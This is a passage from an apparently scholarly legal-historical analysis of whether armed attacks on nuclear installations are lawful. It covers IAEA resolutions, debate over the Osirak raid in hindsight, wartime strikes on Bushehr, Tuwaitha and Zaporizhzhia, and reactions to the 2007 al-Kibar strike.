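Alongside the dispute with Israel, the Conference adopted a series of texts about attacks by any state. In the first, GC(XXVII)/RES/407 of October 1983, it declared that all armed attacks on nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes "should be explicitly prohibited", and urged members to work for binding rules. The resolution passed by 69 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Six Latin American states and Romania sponsored it. Their draft, the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks* (1983), explained that it was needed because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, protected nuclear power stations but not research reactors or other installations.

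Iran put the subject back on the agenda in August 1985, while it was at war with Iraq and Iraqi aircraft were raiding its unfinished reactor at Bushehr. With ten other states, it sponsored *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*, which the Conference adopted as resolution GC(XXIX)/RES/444. Despite the war, it also co-sponsored Iraq's proposal against Israel that year. In resolution 444, the Conference went from saying what the law should be to saying what it was. It considered that any armed attack on or threat against peaceful nuclear facilities "constitutes a violation" of the Charter's principles, of international law and of the Agency's Statute. It also said that the Agency would examine any future attack.

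In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, the Conference shifted its focus from the peaceful purpose of an installation to the danger of attacking it. The IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Against Armed Attacks* (1987), or GC(XXXI)/RES/475, came under an agenda item on nuclear safety. The Conference declared itself "convinced of the need to prohibit armed attacks" on installations that could release radioactive material with grave consequences, and authorised the Director General to help negotiators with technical studies. A ban on those lines could protect a military reactor but would probably not have protected Osirak, which had never run and so contained very little of the material that makes a release dangerous.

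Iran was also behind GC(XXXIV)/RES/533 of 1990, which covered peaceful installations "whether under construction or in operation" and so included unfinished reactors like Bushehr. India proposed amendments, and the draft went straight to the full Conference because the committee had run out of time. The resolution also recognised that an attack on a safeguarded facility would create a situation in which the Security Council would have to act immediately. This gave the Council no new duty, since the Conference cannot instruct it.

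The last text in the series is the IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009), decision GC(53)/DEC/13 of 18 September 2009. In it, the Conference "noted" the resolutions of 1985 and 1990 and repeated the sentence about a violation of the Charter, but added no new rule. Iran sought a stronger text in 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its sites.

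### What the votes show about the law

The General Conference cannot bind states on the use of force, so its resolutions matter mainly as evidence of *opinio juris*. The strength of that evidence depends on what states thought they were voting for.

Several supporters of Resolution 407 said they were voting for a future rule. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Australia saw it as expressing the Conference's desire for action. Japan supported its spirit but wanted negotiators elsewhere to settle which installations a ban would cover. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that a specific ban on attacking nuclear installations already existed.

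The states that withheld support did not defend attacks on reactors. Britain, which voted against, said that the text misdescribed Additional Protocol I and that the Agency was the wrong forum. Italy abstained to avoid prejudging negotiations. Belgium abstained because the text did not make IAEA safeguards the proof of peaceful use. France also abstained, but it wanted broader protection than Belgium did on this point. It feared that if safeguards were the test, states might accept a "pre-emptive attack" as lawful just because the facility's owner had refused inspection.

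Resolution 444 is potentially stronger evidence because the Conference was stating existing law. Its published text gives no vote count, but American votes on related texts show that the United States was willing to apply the Charter's existing ban on force to nuclear sites and unwilling to endorse a new rule for them. According to the State Department, in November 1981 the United States joined 129 other states in the UN General Assembly in supporting a call to refrain from force, "including in particular any armed attack on nuclear installations". In 1985 it supported the essence of the Nordic text on Israel's assurance but would not vote for it because the text raised the need for "additional legal principles".

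The text of Resolution 444 makes no exception for self-defence. Yet in the next paragraph the Conference urged states to adopt binding rules against such attacks, which suggests that it did not think the law already banned them completely. That inference is not conclusive, because states sometimes write a treaty to confirm existing law, as they did in 1948 when the Genocide Convention confirmed that genocide was already a crime. But when the Conference recalled Resolution 444 in 1987, it singled out the paragraphs on negotiating a ban and on technical help, but not the one that called attacks a violation. It returned to that wording in 2009.

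The resolutions are therefore good evidence that states consider an unprovoked attack on a peaceful reactor illegal, as it already was under the Charter. They are much weaker evidence that an attack would be illegal even if the attacker had a valid claim of self-defence. They also do not settle whether a particular site was peaceful, which a government that bombs a nuclear site normally denies.

### Attempts at a binding ban

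India and Pakistan avoided that dispute in a bilateral treaty. Their leaders agreed on the idea in December 1985, after reports that India had considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to take, encourage or participate in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. It does not require a site to be peaceful or under safeguards.

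India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations, with the latitude and longitude of each, every 1 January since 1992, and continued to do so after fighting in Kargil in 1999. The arrangement depends on each side listing its sites honestly, and a secret plant could still cause a dispute. It binds only two states, each of which could retaliate against the other's reactors, so it is little evidence of a general rule.

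Negotiations on a worldwide ban on attacks against nuclear facilities belonged to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984. Negotiators there discussed the ban together with a proposed treaty on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In 1982, Japan submitted a draft that would have banned all attacks on peaceful installations. Others wanted to protect only facilities whose destruction could cause mass casualties, and states disagreed about whether to cover military sites and whether to require safeguards.

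The United States, Britain and France had told the IAEA that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the proper forum, but the Conference works by consensus, so any member could block a treaty. The IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991) records that the Conference re-established its negotiating committee on 24 January 1991. That month, the US-led coalition began bombing Tuwaitha. The talks lapsed soon afterwards without a treaty.

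## Whether Iraq's later weapons programme vindicated the Osirak raid

Ten years after the Osirak raid, Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit international inspectors, who uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. David Kay, who had led some of the inspections, told a US Senate committee in October 1991 that Iraq's nuclear work alone had involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Early estimates put the programme's value at about $5 billion, and later ones at twice that.

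Many people concluded that Israel had been right to bomb Osirak in 1981, which could mean either that the raid had kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb or that it had been lawful. Historians have since found a good deal of evidence against the first claim. Even if the raid had kept him from getting a bomb, that would not make it lawful.

### The case for the raid after 1991

Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the war, was an early and prominent convert. In June 1991 he gave a photograph of the reactor to David Ivri, who had commanded the Israeli air force at the time of the raid. The inscription, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), thanked Ivri for an "outstanding job" that "made our job much easier in Desert Storm", the American campaign against Iraq. That October Cheney thanked Ivri again at a public dinner for Israel's "bold action", according to JTA's *Defense Secretary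 Praises Israel for Destroying Iraqi Nuclear Plant*. But earlier that month he had called Israel's surveillance flights over Iraq "not helpful".

Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) lists Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld among those who believed the raid had probably kept the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* quotes Bill Clinton as calling the raid, in retrospect, "a really good thing". Kenneth Pollack, who had worked at the US National Security Council, accepted that the raid had only set Iraq back. But he thought it was "just enough of a delay to prevent" Saddam Hussein from "ever acquiring" a nuclear weapon, because the Gulf War and the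 inspections came before Saddam could recover.

Max Frankel ran the editorial page of *The New York Times* in 1981, when it condemned the raid as aggression. He later conceded in his memoirs that this was a "major mistake", according to The New York Sun's *What Begin Taught Us*.

Some lawyers came to see the raid as self-defence. Louis René Beres, an American scholar of international law, wrote in 1995 that without it Saddam's forces "might have been equipped with atomic warheads in 1991". In a later column, he and Yoash Tsiddon-Chatto, a former head of planning for the Israeli air force, argued that the raid "now looks very different" and had been lawful. Timothy McCormack's *Self Defense in International Law* (1996) relied less on later events. He argued from the drafting history of the UN Charter and state practice since then that states had kept a right to act before being attacked, and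 concluded that the raid was legitimate "given the particular circumstances of the case".

This view predates the discoveries of 1991. Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, told a Senate committee in 1981 that the raid was legal, as he recalls in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983). He added that Israel owed Iraq compensation for the reactor and for the four lives lost.

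Perhaps the best evidence for Israel's view of Saddam comes from Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes a private meeting on 27 March 1979 at which Saddam laid out a plan for a long war of attrition against Israel. Under this plan, an Iraqi bomb would deter Israel from using its own, and Iraq could then fight to recover the land that Arab states had lost in 1967. Reiter notes that in 1975 Saddam had also publicly described the purchase from France as a first real move towards "an Arab atomic weapon". But in the 1979 meeting he expected to get the bomb from "our Soviet friends", and did not present Osirak as a way to get it.

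### What the reactor could have produced

Saddam's wish for a bomb does not settle whether Osirak could have produced the plutonium for one. The estimates of the reactor's plutonium output that Reiter collects vary enormously. Even the most sophisticated bomb design he considers needs 5 kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or 10 kg with a uranium blanket around the core |
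| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | About 2 kg |
| France | About 4 kg |
| Israel | About 8 kg |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg |

The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Iraq would have found it hard to produce plutonium at Osirak undetected. Reiter reports that making enough for one bomb would have required some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site continuously and had a right to stay until 1989. The extra fuel consumption would also have alerted France, which could have stopped deliveries. The CIA strongly believed that Iraq would struggle to build a uranium blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

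France was also developing a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 per cent, which could not serve as the core of a bomb and was less suitable for making plutonium. In December 1981 it decided to supply only Caramel to a rebuilt reactor. Some experts credit the raid with that decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for this and notes that France had tried to switch Iraq to Caramel in the late 1970s.

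Richard Betts adds in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that a reactor cannot produce a bomb by itself. Iraq would have needed a separate plant to extract plutonium on a significant scale, and had made no move to build one. The Italian hot cells that worried Israel could have extracted some plutonium, but Reiter thinks foreign technicians would have noticed.

Israel was nonetheless partly right about the reactor's purpose. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, explains in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to gain the know-how to run a more suitable reactor later, out of the inspectors' sight, and did not intend to make its plutonium at Osirak itself.

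### How the raid changed Iraq's programme

Before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized", according to Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (Arms Control Association, 2012). Saddam had even jailed two of his senior nuclear scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar.

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought Jafar back to work on a weapon. That month Iraq set up a secret programme with its own organisation, staff and budget and a clear mandate from Saddam, according to an article by Braut-Hegghammer reproduced in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear* (2011). Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how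 to deceive them," he said, according to Reiter. IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a wreck while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their buildings.

Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million in 1981 to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave CNN the same figures in 2003, but several people who knew the programme have accused him of exaggeration or worse. The later figures are credible because they match Kay's testimony and the higher cost estimates from the 1990s, but the 1981 figures are less certain.

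The comparison is also better evidence of where Iraq ended up than of the raid's immediate effect. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes years of meetings and infighting. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. Saddam then put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge. Kamil ignored a ban on seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the programme began to advance. The raid therefore explains Saddam's decision of 1981 better than the size of the programme ten years later.

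When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Betts suggests that Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year, but that is hard to reconcile with Iraq having only one working centrifuge.

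### Did losing the reactor still cost Iraq time?

Reiter considers Tamsett's defence of the raid the best-argued. Tamsett starts from the fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult, and that without the raid Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors.

The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the raid a significant setback but said it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) writes that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but concludes that its most important consequence was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts, in a passage that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes.

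Reiter replies that Tamsett compares the real Iraq with an imaginary one in which Osirak produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year and nobody noticed. Iraq did start designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but probably only because it had lost Osirak, and it planned to use parts from the wreckage. The design never got beyond theoretical studies. By 1991, Iraqi scientists also still had several bomb design problems to solve, which would have delayed them whichever material they used.

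The raid probably slowed Iraq down on the plutonium route, but France and the inspectors would probably have blocked that route anyway. Jeffrey Lewis (2005), an arms control scholar, saw the choice as one between a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a secret enrichment programme, and would "rather have the former". Reiter concedes that Saddam might eventually have started a secret programme without the raid, but thinks the raid made him do it sooner.

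### Why hindsight does not settle the legal question

Even if the raid had permanently ended Iraq's programme, that result would not have made it lawful. Whether force is necessary depends on the situation when a state uses it and on what the state could know at the time. Wilmshurst's principles leave the first judgement of imminence to the threatened state, but require it to act in good faith and on grounds that others can assess objectively. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and refused to allow the United States a measure of discretion.

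Under an objective test, other governments can examine the attacker's evidence, but the attacker cannot add evidence that emerged ten years later. If it could, the Security Council could not have judged the raid in June 1981, and any government could bomb first and hope to find a justification afterwards. By the same reasoning, finding hidden weapons after the 2003 invasion of Iraq would not have made that invasion self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is excused if it honestly and reasonably, but wrongly, believed an attack was coming, but that dispute also concerns the situation at the time of the strike.

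The secret programme of the 1980s is an especially weak justification, because Iraq created it after the raid and largely in response to it. Pollack's argument has a similar problem, because it depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

The record of the 1979 meeting is more relevant because it concerns what Saddam wanted before the raid. It makes Israel's fears look more reasonable and supports the view that Israel acted in good faith. It does not show that an attack was imminent, since Saddam was describing a future war that depended on a weapon he did not have. The Irish and Philippine delegates had rejected Israel's claim in 1981 even on the assumption that Iraq was building a bomb, so the later discoveries do not affect their reasoning.

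Other delegates had relied on the IAEA's clean report, which covered the nuclear material Iraq had declared by 1981. The discoveries do not disprove that report, but they do bear out one of Israel's general complaints about inspection. Inspectors saw only what Iraq declared, and Iraq hid a huge programme from them for most of a decade.

### Whether any state withdrew its condemnation

No government is known to have formally withdrawn its 1981 vote, and the Security Council has never rescinded Resolution 487. Cheney was a serving member of the US government when he thanked Ivri, but he praised the raid's usefulness and did not say that it had been legal, so his words are poor evidence of *opinio juris*. The United States had condemned the raid because Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, and what inspectors found in 1991 is irrelevant to that objection.

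Iraq's claim for redress also continued after Saddam's death. In February 2009 Mohammed Naji Mohammed, a member of the governing coalition, wanted parliament to demand at least $1 billion from Israel, according to a chronology by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

Hindsight has had more influence on how officials talk about later strikes. Reiter notes that in late 2004 both the United States and Israel invoked Osirak's success while considering military action against Iran. In January 2005 Cheney, by then vice president, said that Israel might "act first" against Iran and leave others to clean up "the diplomatic mess afterwards".

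Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots who bombed Osirak, still treats the raid as a model. *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin 2018) sets out the policy that grew from it: Israel must not let hostile states that call for its destruction develop nuclear weapons. In June 2025, during the strikes on Iran and fourteen years after Braut-Hegghammer's findings were published, he wrote in *The New York Times* that "we eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions" in a single operation. The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* quotes and disputes this claim.

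## Strikes on nuclear sites in wars already under way

Iran attacked the Osirak reactor on 30 September 1980, eight months before Israel bombed it, and no UN body condemned the Iranian attack. Iran and Iraq were already at war, which changed what other governments had to judge.

When a raid opens a conflict, the main legal question is whether the attacker may use force at all. Once two states are fighting, governments rarely reopen that question after another raid and instead debate whether the laws of war allow an attack on that target. A state that started the war illegally is still in the wrong, but other governments seldom repeat this after each raid.

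### Iran's raid on Tuwaitha, 1980

Two Iranian Phantom jets bombed the Osirak reactor, which was still under construction. Iraq had accepted safeguards. The jets belonged to a larger group that was attacking an ordinary power station near Baghdad, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS reports minor damage to the reactor. The bombs also hit laboratories and pipework. FAS adds that Israel's chief of army intelligence had urged Iran that month to bomb Osirak.

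Iraq did not take Iran's 1980 raid on its nuclear research centre to the Security Council, the General Assembly or the IAEA, and none of them took it up on their own initiative. Iraq had little to gain from a debate because it had just invaded Iran, so Iran could point to an actual armed attack, which Israel could not do when it bombed the site the following June. Iran therefore never had to explain at the UN why a research centre was a military objective.

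### Iraq's attacks on Bushehr, 1984 to 1988

Iran did complain when its own plant at Bushehr, two unfinished power reactors on the Gulf coast, was attacked. In the IAEA's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1984), Iran reported that an Iraqi missile had hit the edge of the site on 24 March 1984 and damaged a workshop. It asked for an emergency session of the Board of Governors, citing the General Conference's Resolution 407, adopted five months earlier, and Iran's own support for Iraq over Osirak.

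Hans Blix, the Director General, refused to call a Board meeting. He noted that the plant was unfinished, that it held no fissionable material whose release could be dangerous, and that the Board would meet in less than four weeks. Iran then put the attack on the agenda for that meeting. Iraq called the report "totally unfounded and a clear fabrication". The IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of Iraq* (1984) records the discussion on 5 June, when Iraq proposed dropping the item and Egypt agreed. Iran, which was not a member of the Board, said it was entitled to "the treatment received by Iraq in similar circumstances". Nobody else spoke, and the Board dropped the item without a vote.

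In 1981 the Board had condemned Israel within five days of its raid on Osirak, but the two cases were less similar than Iran suggested. Israel had admitted the raid, destroyed the reactor and killed several people. Osirak also had nuclear fuel under inspection, while Bushehr had none.

These differences shrank as the raids continued. Two missiles killed an employee on 12 February 1985, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1985), and Iran reported further attacks in March 1985 and July 1986. The worst attack came on 17 November 1987, when Iraq struck twice in one day. Iran said in the IAEA's *Telex Messages to the Director General* (1987) that the first raid killed nine staff and a foreign expert, and that an Iraqi military communiqué had confirmed the attack. Iran reported another raid two days later.

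By then Iran could also quote Resolution 444's promise that the Agency would examine any future attack, and it asked Blix to condemn Iraq. Blix sent condolences and offered a team of experts but did not condemn anyone. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, he told Iran that it was not the Agency's function to judge "whether damage is the result of deliberate and perhaps illegal attacks" or a side effect of attacks on military targets.

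In a war, a bomb that hits a nuclear site may have been meant for a lawful target nearby, so a critic needs to know what the attacker was aiming at. This question did not arise over Osirak, because Israel said it had meant to destroy the reactor. Iraq, however, had laid the basis for arguing that any bomb that hit Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant was meant for another target. In the IAEA's *Statement Made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987), Iraq denied ever attacking the plant and said it stood by its promise to spare peaceful nuclear sites, especially those open to IAEA inspection. It added that the port of Bushehr was a declared war zone, and that the plant had no nuclear material and was not under safeguards.

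Iran had told the Agency three days earlier that nuclear material was now at the site. It had also reported an Iraqi threat to bomb the plant in late January, so it may have hoped that the material would protect the buildings, but the material did not prevent the November raids. After the raids Iran warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which nuclear experts discounted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran*. Blix replied, in a message that the IAEA also circulated, that the small amount of material stored there could not create a significant radiological hazard, and that the Agency had not yet decided whether the material needed inspecting.

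Reza Amrollahi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, answered that the Agency's mild reactions "border on tacit approval". He asked how much nuclear material Iran would need to keep at Bushehr to protect it from further attack, if the amount mattered. The Security Council called for a ceasefire in the war but did not condemn the raids on the plant.

### The bombing of Tuwaitha in 1991

The US-led coalition bombed two working research reactors at Tuwaitha in January 1991. The British physicist Dombey, in *Arms and Saddam* (1991), describes them as small, supplied by the Soviet Union and France, and used for physics, chemistry and medicine. IAEA inspectors had visited in November 1990 and found no sign that Iraq had diverted nuclear material. Dombey adds that Iraq shut the reactors down before the bombing and tried to move fuel and equipment away. *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from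 Military Attack* (1992), an American law journal article, reports that little or no radioactivity escaped.

On paper, the legal case against this attack was stronger than it had been for Bushehr. Both reactors were under safeguards, Resolution 487 still stood, and four months earlier the IAEA's General Conference had said it expected the Security Council to act immediately after any attack on a safeguarded site. The UN General Assembly had also passed a resolution on prohibiting attacks on nuclear facilities on 4 December, about six weeks before the bombing.

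Almost nobody protested against the bombing of Tuwaitha. Blix mentioned it to the IAEA Board in February, but the Board did not discuss it then. By August, when the IAEA reported on the subject to its members, the Board had still not considered the bombing in light of the 1990 resolution. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of parliament's debates, a British minister said in February that the government had received no communication from Blix about Tuwaitha. While the air raids continued, Iraq refused to tell the IAEA what had happened to its nuclear material.

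The main reason for the silence was Security Council Resolution 678 of 29 November 1990, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area. The General Conference had left it to the Council to respond to attacks on safeguarded sites, and the Council had already authorised this war. The IAEA's August report called the campaign "UN-authorized military action". The United States, Britain and France, which could each veto Council resolutions, were also fighting in the coalition.

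Resolution 678 authorized the coalition to use force against Iraq but did not settle whether two inspected research reactors were lawful targets. Lord Kennet, a member of the House of Lords, asked the British government to explain how bombing them had helped to liberate Kuwait. In its reply, recorded in Hansard (1991), the government cited the resolution's phrase "all necessary means" and the coalition's care to limit contamination, but did not explain how the bombing had helped.

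Dombey reports that the British Foreign Office's arms control department accepted attacking an Iraqi facility only if it threatened allied forces or supported the occupation of Kuwait. He did not think the reactors did either, and he called the bombing "a very alarming precedent". The best counterargument is that restoring peace in the area was a broader aim than freeing Kuwait, and could include stopping Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. According to Hansard, Lord Reay, speaking for the government, said that the latest inspection had been satisfactory but that Iraq was still trying to acquire a nuclear weapon. Inspectors later learned that scientists at Tuwaitha had been studying three ways to enrich uranium. This strengthens the case for attacking the research centre, but does less to justify bombing the reactors, which do not enrich uranium.

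The low risk of contamination probably helps explain the silence in January. The 1977 protocol's protection for power stations did not extend to research reactors, and according to the 1992 article, a Swedish proposal for a wider ban would have left out the two at Tuwaitha because they were too small. Iraq's breach of its safeguards agreement cannot explain the silence, because the Board did not find a breach until July.

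The IAEA acted faster that summer, when fighting in Yugoslavia raised fears for the Krško nuclear power station. On 4 July its acting head wrote to ask Yugoslavia's president to confirm that all necessary precautions were in place, and the foreign ministry replied four days later that the plant's safety remained a concern of the government. No damage to Krško was reported, but an attack on the power station could have had far worse consequences than the bombing of two small reactors that Iraq had already shut down.

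### Russia's seizure of Zaporizhzhia

Danger to the public also shaped the reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian troops took the Chernobyl site on 24 February. On 3 March the IAEA's Board deplored Russia's actions, including "forcefully seizing control of nuclear facilities", and called on Russia to stop all actions against such facilities, according to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a Resolution* (2022). Deccan Herald (2022) reported that Russia and China voted against the resolution and that India, Pakistan, South Africa, Senegal and Vietnam abstained.

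That night fighting reached Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Shelling set fire to a training building but hit none of the six reactors, and radiation levels stayed normal. The United Nations' *Fighting at Ukraine Nuclear Power Site Irresponsible, against Geneva Conventions* records the speeches at the Security Council meeting the next day. Ukraine accused Russia of nuclear terrorism and said several employees had died. Russia said that it had been guarding the plant since 28 February, that Ukrainian saboteurs had started the fire and that no staff were hurt.

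Britain told the Council that no state had ever before attacked a fuelled, working nuclear power plant. Ireland nearly repeated Resolution 444, saying that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, the IAEA's Statute and the laws of war. This is good evidence of *opinio juris*, because Ireland gave legal grounds. China and India expressed concern about nuclear safety without blaming Russia. Because Russia could veto any condemnation by the Council, its critics turned to bodies where it had no veto.

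The IAEA Board of Governors called on Russia to leave the Zaporizhzhia plant in September 2022 and again that November (Cyprus Mail, 2022). In 2024 the UN General Assembly demanded the plant's return (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Demanding Russian Federation Immediately Return Full Control*). In March 2026 the Board adopted a resolution about attacks on the electricity network that Ukraine's nuclear plants need to stay safe, the state nuclear company reported (Energoatom, *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution*, 2026).

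| Date | Body | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | IAEA Board | Russian actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| 17 November 2022 | IAEA Board | Russian withdrawal from Zaporizhzhia | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| 11 July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Return of Zaporizhzhia to Ukraine | 99 | 9 | 60 |
| March 2026 | IAEA Board | Attacks on power supplies to nuclear plants | 20 | 4 | 10 |

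The fall in the Board's majority is weak evidence that states' legal views changed, since the texts differed and so did the Board's membership.

The critics objected to the invasion as well as to the choice of target. The Board's 2022 resolution referred to Russian aggression and called for Ukraine to regain control of its plants, a demand that would have made sense even if Russia had taken them without fighting. Zaporizhzhia is therefore a poor test of how states judge an attack on a nuclear site when they do not object to the attacker's involvement in the war.

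The later attacks around the plant are closer to such a test, because Russia held the plant at the time. In May 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, set out five principles, the first of which was that nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it. In April 2024 he told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had confirmed a direct strike on the dome of one reactor building that caused superficial damage.

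In July 2026 Grossi condemned a drone strike that, according to Russia, had killed the plant's chief engineer (Xinhua, *IAEA condemns reported drone strike killing ZNPP chief engineer*, 2026). In August an attack on a bus stop and the plant's industrial zone killed one person and injured 15. Grossi called it unacceptable, but the IAEA did not say who was responsible (Герцен, *Гросси назвал атаки на остановку и промзону ЗАЭС неприемлемыми*, a Russian magazine report). On 9 November he again condemned deadly attacks on the staff (РИА Новости, *Гросси решительно осудил атаки на сотрудников ЗАЭС*, 2026). Grossi has been more willing than Blix to condemn an attack, but in August the Agency was just as reluctant to name the attacker.

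### What wartime raids show about a first strike

None of these attackers claimed a right to bomb a reactor because of what it might produce years later. Iran was already under attack in 1980. For most of the war, Iraq denied raiding Bushehr. The coalition relied on Security Council authorisation, and Russia said it was protecting the plant it had seized. Silence can count as acquiescence only if an attacker has claimed a right, so the muted reactions to Tuwaitha and Bushehr do not support preventive self-defence. Counting how few raids on nuclear sites drew condemnation is misleading if the count mixes wartime raids with first strikes.

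The two raids on Osirak are the closest comparison available, since Iran and Israel bombed the same unfinished reactor within a year of each other. Iran was already at war with Iraq, which is probably a large part of why only Israel faced condemnation. But Israel also did far more damage, and Iraq complained only about Israel, so the comparison cannot isolate the war's effect.

The wartime cases are better evidence of whether a special ban on attacking peaceful nuclear sites exists. Resolution 444 makes no exception for war. If states had believed that such a ban already bound them, more than just the attacked state should have protested on legal grounds after the deaths at Bushehr in 1987 and the destruction of two inspected reactors in 1991. Some governments may have kept quiet because they disliked Iran or Iraq, but the lack of wider protest fits a narrower view, that the legality of an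 attack depends on the war, the target and the danger to civilians.

An attacker therefore has a reason to present a first strike as part of an existing war. In 1981 Israel cited its long-standing state of war with Iraq, but the two countries were not fighting, and the Security Council did not treat the Osirak raid as a wartime attack. A similar claim was made about the strikes on Iran.

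## Whether silence after the 2007 al-Kibar strike counts as consent

Soon after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in the Deir al-Zour region of eastern Syria. Syria had been building it in secret with North Korean help. According to *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018), it was the same type as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Israel and Syria had never made peace, but a 1974 agreement had separated their forces and they were not fighting, so the attack was a first strike, like the Osirak raid.

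The Security Council held nine meetings on the Osirak raid and unanimously condemned it, but after al-Kibar it held no debate and adopted no resolution. Lawyers have argued since then about whether other governments' near-silence meant they accepted a right to destroy an enemy's reactor before it can contribute to a bomb.

### What Syria, Israel and the United States disclosed

Syria complained to the United Nations within three days of the strike but did not mention a reactor or any other target. In *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007), its ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, wrote that Israeli aircraft had crossed the border from the direction of the Mediterranean, broken the sound barrier, and dropped "some munitions" as they left, without causing injuries or damage. He called this aggression and a breach of the UN Charter. Syria later described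 the destroyed building as an ordinary military installation.

JTA's *Syria complains to U.N* (2007) reported that Israel had neither confirmed nor denied the flight. Israel's military censor allowed Israeli media to describe the country's role only if they attributed the details to foreign sources. Israel gave no public legal justification, whereas in 1981 it had claimed responsibility within a day and argued its case before the Council.

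According to Chachko, the United States turned a blind eye to the operation and implicitly encouraged it. When CNN reported that the target had been an Iranian arms shipment, a State Department spokesman refused to confirm the story, according to VOA. The United States withheld its evidence of a reactor until April 2008, when it published photographs of the building and said that North Korea had helped build it. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

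Few governments protested. North Korea did so within days, but it had helped to build the reactor. Most Arab governments said nothing.

### Why some lawyers see growing tolerance

In 1981 and 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in a hostile state shortly before it could start up. The United States voted to condemn the first strike but encouraged the second. Governments had firmly expressed their view of self-defence after Osirak, and most had an obvious chance to repeat it in 2007 if they still held it, but they did not.

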